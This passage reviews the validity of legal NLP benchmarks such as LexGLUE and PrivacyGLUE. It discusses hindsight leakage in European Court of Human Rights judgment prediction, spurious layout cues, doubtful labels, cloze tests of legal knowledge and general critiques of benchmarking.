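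For the first few weeks, the researchers also had the law students use the labelling scheme of OPP-115, the dataset behind three of PrivacyGLUE's seven tasks. Agreement was about the same under both schemes at first. The students then needed fewer clarifications for the researchers' own questions, but just as many for the OPP scheme. This is a reason to check the OPP-115 labels, but it does not show that they are wrong. The scheme's designers meant it for short passages, while the students were applying it to whole policies. Almost all of the students had also studied consumer contracts with the same two professors, one of whom designed the rival scheme.

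Some labels in PrivacyGLUE look doubtful even to a lay reader. In one PrivacyQA example, a user asks whether an app protects account details from other people. The policy sentence explains which messages are encrypted by Viber, a messaging service, and it is labelled "Irrelevant". BERT predicted that label and PrivBERT did not, so PrivBERT was marked wrong for an answer that many people would accept.

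### Facts written after the judgment

In the two ECtHR tasks, the input may contain traces of the answer. A model gets the "facts" section of a published judgment, which court staff finalise only after the judges have decided, so a lawyer advising a client before the hearing does not have this text. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, point out that this section is not a neutral record. The parties dispute what happened, witnesses change their accounts, and the court keeps only the facts that matter under the rules it applies.

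A review of 171 papers on predicting court decisions found that only 12, or 7%, used data suitable for predicting future decisions. Some of the others report accuracies of 98% or 99%. Among the suitable studies that work from text, only one exceeds 70%.

*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained on the facts from final judgments with models trained on earlier summaries of the same cases. The court sends some complaints, with a summary of the facts, to the government concerned, often years before it rules. The study matched these summaries with the later decisions. According to Medvedeva and McBride, the best model, a hierarchical BERT, had an F1 of 0.92 on the facts from the final judgments and 0.64 on the earlier summaries.

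Other factors besides hindsight probably contributed to this 28-point gap. The early summary gives only the applicant's side, whereas the judgment also reflects the government's reply and any investigation. Document format may matter too, because the researchers counted complaints that the court had declared inadmissible as cases without a violation, and decisions on such complaints are laid out differently from judgments. A model that recognised the layout could have predicted many outcomes without using the facts. LexGLUE contains only admissible cases, so hindsight may inflate its scores by much less than 28 points.

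Using these texts can also be defended. Medvedeva and colleagues note that, according to earlier studies, the facts section does not mention the outcome and its contents could have been available before the decision. They add that classifying decided cases can help to identify the factors that influenced a court. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023), by Medvedeva and two co-authors, proposes separate names for identifying an outcome, categorising judgments by outcome and forecasting an outcome. In these terms, ECtHR A is categorisation, although the LexGLUE paper introduces this line of research as "forecasting".

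The objection hardly affects the other LexGLUE tasks. In SCOTUS, for example, the model sorts finished Supreme Court opinions by topic, and a publisher doing the same job would also have the finished opinions.

### Misleading cues

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) show in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* how much a document's layout can matter. They first used a 2019 dataset in which a model predicts whether the court found any violation. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases were inadmissible and were labelled as having no violation. Nearly all of these began with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, which the other cases lacked. Their paragraph numbers were also lower, because they had no procedure section before the facts.

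A model built on Legal-BERT had a macro-F1 of 81.2 on this dataset. When the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its score fell to 51.2. When they also deleted the numbers from the training cases and retrained the model, it scored 82.7. The original model had therefore relied on numbers it did not need. Adding the single word "represented" to a case with a violation also reversed the model's prediction.

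LexGLUE does not contain these cues, but it may contain others. Some violations are alleged mostly against a few governments, so a model can score higher by working out which country a case concerns, although judges must not decide on that basis. LexGLUE has no separate field for the country, but the facts often reveal it. Chalkidis and colleagues hope that a public benchmark will ease concerns about models that use information the law disregards.

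Santosh and his co-authors tried to remove such information. Simple decision trees found words that predicted the outcome, and an expert on the court marked those that had no legal relevance. During training, extra classifiers then tried to recover the country, the length of the document and the irrelevant words from the encoder's output. The encoder was trained to minimise

L(labels) − Σ λₖ L(distractor k)

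where L measures prediction error and λₖ is the weight given to distractor k. Because of the minus sign, the encoder does better when the distractors are hard to recover.

To check the effect, the researchers took the paragraphs that most influenced each prediction and compared them with those that an expert had marked as important. The overlap is the percentage of the model's paragraphs that the expert had also marked:

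| Task | Overlap, random paragraphs | Overlap, ordinary model | Overlap, distractors removed | Macro-F1, ordinary model | Macro-F1, distractors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| ECtHR B | 36.7 | 39.1 | 44.8 | 68.4 | 66.8 |

The ordinary model's overlap is only about one standard error above that of randomly chosen paragraphs. Removing the distractors increases the overlap by almost 6 points but slightly lowers macro-F1. A leaderboard would therefore rank the model that agrees better with the expert below the ordinary model.

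The overlap figures come from only 50 cases, and the expert marked paragraphs that indicated an allegation, which may not be the ones that determine whether there was a violation. Santosh and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how reliably the methods used trace a model's prediction to parts of its input. Low overlap is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the model ignores the law.

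In another experiment, the researchers told the model which articles the applicant had invoked, as the judges would know, and its macro-F1 on ECtHR A rose from 58.8 to 68.2. Many of its errors therefore seem to come from not knowing what the complaint was about. For a few common articles, the court also finds a violation in most cases where an applicant alleges one. A model can do well on these articles by recognising the subject of a case, without weighing whether the state broke the Convention.

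### PrivBERT and BERT on PrivacyQA

Shankar and colleagues looked for signs of specialist knowledge by comparing PrivBERT's answers with those of other models. They paired each of PrivBERT's ten runs with each of the other model's ten. For each test example, they recorded whether both models, only one or neither was right, and took the most common result across the 100 pairs. In PrivacyQA, 71% of the examples that only PrivBERT got right are labelled "Relevant", while 61% of those that only BERT got right are labelled "Irrelevant". They infer that PrivBERT specialises in relevant sentences, which may require more knowledge of privacy, and BERT in irrelevant ones.

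The conclusion about BERT is doubtful. At least 89% of all PrivacyQA examples are irrelevant, so a group in which only 61% are irrelevant has an unusually high share of relevant ones. The two models evidently disagree more often on relevant sentences than on irrelevant ones, whichever model is right.

PrivBERT's advantage on relevant sentences could come from knowledge, or PrivBERT might just label more sentences as relevant. That alone would normally lower accuracy, because most sentences are irrelevant, yet PrivBERT's accuracy is slightly higher than BERT's. This suggests that PrivBERT is somewhat better at distinguishing relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. A clearer test would compare the models at cut-offs where both flag the same number of sentences.

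The team also suggests that PrivBERT got one example right because the sentence contains terms such as "third parties" and "explicit consent", and that BERT got another right because its training data included Wikipedia text about encryption. These are guesses, which the team plans to check by measuring which words influence the predictions.

### Cloze tests of legal knowledge

Cloze tests measure what a model has learned before fine-tuning. *LeXFiles and LegalLAMA* (Chalkidis, Garneau and colleagues, 2023) introduces eight of them, created from legal texts. In one, the model must fill in the article number in a paragraph from a human-rights judgment. In others, it must supply a legal term, a criminal charge or the title of a contract section.

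The score is the mean reciprocal rank. A model gets 1 if it ranks the right word first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. For the charge "drug trafficking", a model that ranks one of the words first and the other second gets (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75.

The researchers then fine-tuned the same seven models on five LexGLUE tasks and ContractNLI. They made only one pass through each training set, because longer training would increasingly overwrite what the models already knew. The published averages in the table are harmonic means, and the last column is a plain average calculated from the same results:

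| Model | Size | Cloze score | Task score, micro-F1 | Task score, plain average of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexLM | base | 70.8 | 59.0 | 45.2 |
| Legal-BERT | base | 54.8 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| CaseLaw-BERT | base | 38.0 | 53.9 | 45.6 |
| RoBERTa | base | 33.1 | 58.4 | 44.4 |
| LexLM | large | 77.4 | 73.3 | 57.6 |
| RoBERTa | large | 41.3 | 71.5 | 55.1 |
| PoL-BERT | large | 36.8 | 69.5 | 53.5 |

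LexLM is a version of RoBERTa pretrained further on LeXFiles, its developers' collection of legal texts from six legal systems. PoL-BERT was pretrained from scratch, mostly on American legal texts.

Chalkidis and colleagues find no correlation between legal knowledge and task scores among the base models but a full correlation among the large ones. The evidence for both findings is weak. There are only three large models, which would rank in the same order on both measures one time in six by chance. The ranking of the base models depends on the metric, since RoBERTa is second on the published task score but last on the plain average of macro-F1.

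Model size has a much clearer effect. RoBERTa-large has a lower cloze score than Legal-BERT but scores 16.5 points higher on the tasks. A higher task score is therefore not a reliable sign of more legal knowledge when the models differ in size.

Even a closely related cloze test can fail to predict a task score. Legal-BERT scores 91.1 at filling in article numbers, and RoBERTa-base scores 39.8. Yet on ECtHR B, where a model predicts which articles an applicant invokes, Legal-BERT trails RoBERTa-base by 2.1 points of micro-F1 after one pass through the training data. With LexGLUE's longer training, it leads by 3.1 points. Scores after one pass may reflect a model's learning speed as much as its legal knowledge, and the two studies also handled long documents differently.

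Cloze tests have their own validity problems. A model may supply the right term without understanding it, because the term often appears near the other words. Some questions are nearly unanswerable. In one, the missing charge is "computer crime", and the only clues are the number of a New York statute and the date it took effect. The best model proposed "sexual" and "abuse". The benchmark's paper refers only to a primitive form of understanding and describes removing questions that are too easy or impossible as desirable.

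ModernBERT allows a better comparison because the model's design and size stay the same. After further pretraining on US court opinions, Stammbach's large version had the highest cloze scores for American legal terms and crimes, and also improved on the tasks about American cases. Its cloze score for terms used by the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) fell. The agreement between the two American measures is some evidence that the task scores reflect familiarity with American law, or at least with its language. Fine-tuning the same model on the ECtHR tasks would show whether its scores there fall too.

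### Whole documents and coverage of the field

A benchmark can represent a field only as far as the available data allow. Chalkidis and colleagues note that contracts are often trade secrets, copyright protects legal scholarship, and many court decisions are not public. Even a careful selection of public datasets therefore leaves out much of what lawyers read and write.

Even for public documents, the tasks often leave out context that a lawyer would use. In *Can LLMs Read Privacy Policies Like Lawyers?* (2025), an earlier draft of their paper on annotation, Marotta-Wurgler and Stein criticise legal benchmarks for relying on labels for single clauses, stylised cases and simplified questions. They explain that a contract's meaning often depends on several clauses spread over a set of documents. Amazon's privacy policy, for example, refers readers to a separate notice about cookies. Silence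 can matter as well, because the law may supply a rule where a policy has none. A model that classifies one sentence from a contract, as in UNFAIR-ToS, does not have to combine clauses or account for what the contract omits.

The paper's own questions require a model to consider all the documents. The paper scores prompted models by cross-entropy, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the students' answers (lower is better). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same average, 0.175 and 0.177, compared with 0.456 for random guessing. GPT-4o did better on the ten questions about California's privacy law (0.204 against 0.299), while Gemini did far better on the two about building privacy into a company's practices (0.053 against 0.340).

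Marotta-Wurgler and Stein conclude that a model's ability to answer one legal question does not predict its ability to answer another, even on a topic as narrow as how a company shares data. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, and the prompt they used may have suited some models better than others. But if a model's skill varies this much between questions about privacy policies, seven datasets are a small basis for conclusions about law as a whole.

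The form of a question can also change a score. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark made from 340 law exams, found that models' accuracy consistently fell as the number of answer options grew, partly because guessing becomes harder. An accuracy of 75% on CaseHOLD therefore partly reflects its use of five options.

### Evidence from practice

A direct test of predictive validity would compare models' benchmark scores with lawyers' ratings of the models' work on new documents. Neither LexGLUE nor PrivacyGLUE includes such a comparison. With LexGLUE's seven encoders, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a convincing study would need either more models or a very strong correlation. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 31.2% included a comparison of their results with a more realistic setting.

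The drop from 0.92 to 0.64 on human-rights cases is some of the closest evidence available, because the lower score comes from replacing the benchmark's input with text that existed before the judgment. Medvedeva and colleagues describe a similar result from the United States, where researchers tried to predict whether a bar association would investigate a complaint about a lawyer. The best F1 was 0.52 from the text of the complaint alone, and it reached 0.70 only with codes that staff assigned after reading the complaint. In both examples, the higher score depended on work that people had done later in the process.

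Studies with users are also discouraging so far. Santosh and colleagues cite a small 2021 study in which a model highlighted the passages that influenced its prediction of a case's outcome, but participants did not find the highlights useful for making their own predictions. For their own study, Santosh and colleagues had an expert rate the highlights for 40 predictions on a scale from −2 to 2. The average rating for whether the model had considered enough of the text was 0.15 before they removed country, length and irrelevant words as cues, and 0.55 afterwards.

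Medvedeva and McBride argue that the right test depends on who will use the system. A person thinking of applying to the European Court of Human Rights could use their own account or the facts in earlier domestic rulings, both usually in the language of the country where they live. A law firm could use its written submissions. Once the court has sent a complaint to the government, both sides have the court's summary and could use a forecast to decide whether to settle. A single score cannot cover all these uses. Lawyers also rarely simply predict a win or a loss, since the law may change or the court may not accept their client's account.

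Some benchmark makers are cautious about practical use. *LEXam* says that its tasks reflect authentic legal reasoning, but that the benchmark is intended only for research and education. Shankar and colleagues want PrivacyGLUE to help practitioners choose a model, but advise developers to analyse the risks before using one in an application.

### General critiques and the case for benchmarks

Similar doubts apply to benchmarks outside specialised fields. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Denton and their co-authors object that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as milestones towards general AI, although no fixed set of tasks can measure general ability. Chalkidis and colleagues reply that LexGLUE cannot cover the whole legal world either, but that its datasets are representative and have some connection to practical uses. The reply is partly fair,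 since a claim about seven legal tasks is much narrower than one about intelligence. It would be stronger if they had shown what the datasets represent, for instance by comparing them with a survey of the tasks lawyers do.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, worry that unreliable and biased systems score so highly on standard benchmarks that better systems have little room to show an improvement. They reject the popular remedy of collecting examples that current models get wrong, because it guarantees low scores without showing which abilities the models lack. A chronological split also makes a test harder, but in the way that real use would, so this objection does not apply to it.

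The LexGLUE paper lists four criteria for a good benchmark: validity, annotation quality, statistical power and social bias. Chalkidis and colleagues plan to favour datasets that meet these criteria in later versions, which implies that the current ones may not. LexGLUE does not measure annotation quality or test for social bias, although Santosh and colleagues mention a separate study that found differences in performance on human-rights cases by country and by the applicant's age and gender.

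Bean and colleagues found that such gaps are widespread when a team of 29 experts reviewed benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some of the experts' judgements were subjective, and pairs who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect). The search also favoured benchmarks for large language models. It did not cover the journal that published PrivacyGLUE, and LexGLUE's abstract does not contain the search terms. PrivacyGLUE does better on statistics than most of the reviewed papers because it reports significance tests over ten seeds.

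The main argument for benchmarks is that they make controlled comparisons quick. Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned five models with ten seeds on seven tasks in about 180 hours on a single workstation. By contrast, a law student typically needed 89 minutes to answer Marotta-Wurgler and Stein's questions about one company's policies. With two students for each of 149 companies, that comes to roughly 440 hours, and experts judging models' answers would have to do new work for every model. Chalkidis and colleagues also note that earlier papers on the same legal task often used different metrics, which made their results hard to compare.

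A comparison can also survive flaws that would spoil an absolute score. Suppose two models answer yes/no questions with true accuracies of 90% and 85%, and 12% of the labels are wrong at random. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

0.88a + 0.12(1 − a)

The two models score 80.4% and 76.6%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the models shrinks from 5 points to 3.8, but the better model still leads.

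Misleading cues are a bigger problem because they can help one model more than another. On the 2019 dataset of human-rights cases, the model that relied on paragraph numbers scored within 1.5 points of the one trained without them, and the difference between them became clear only when the numbers were deleted. Benchmark makers could routinely check for such cues by deleting a suspected one from the test set and scoring the trained models again, which requires no new labels or further training.
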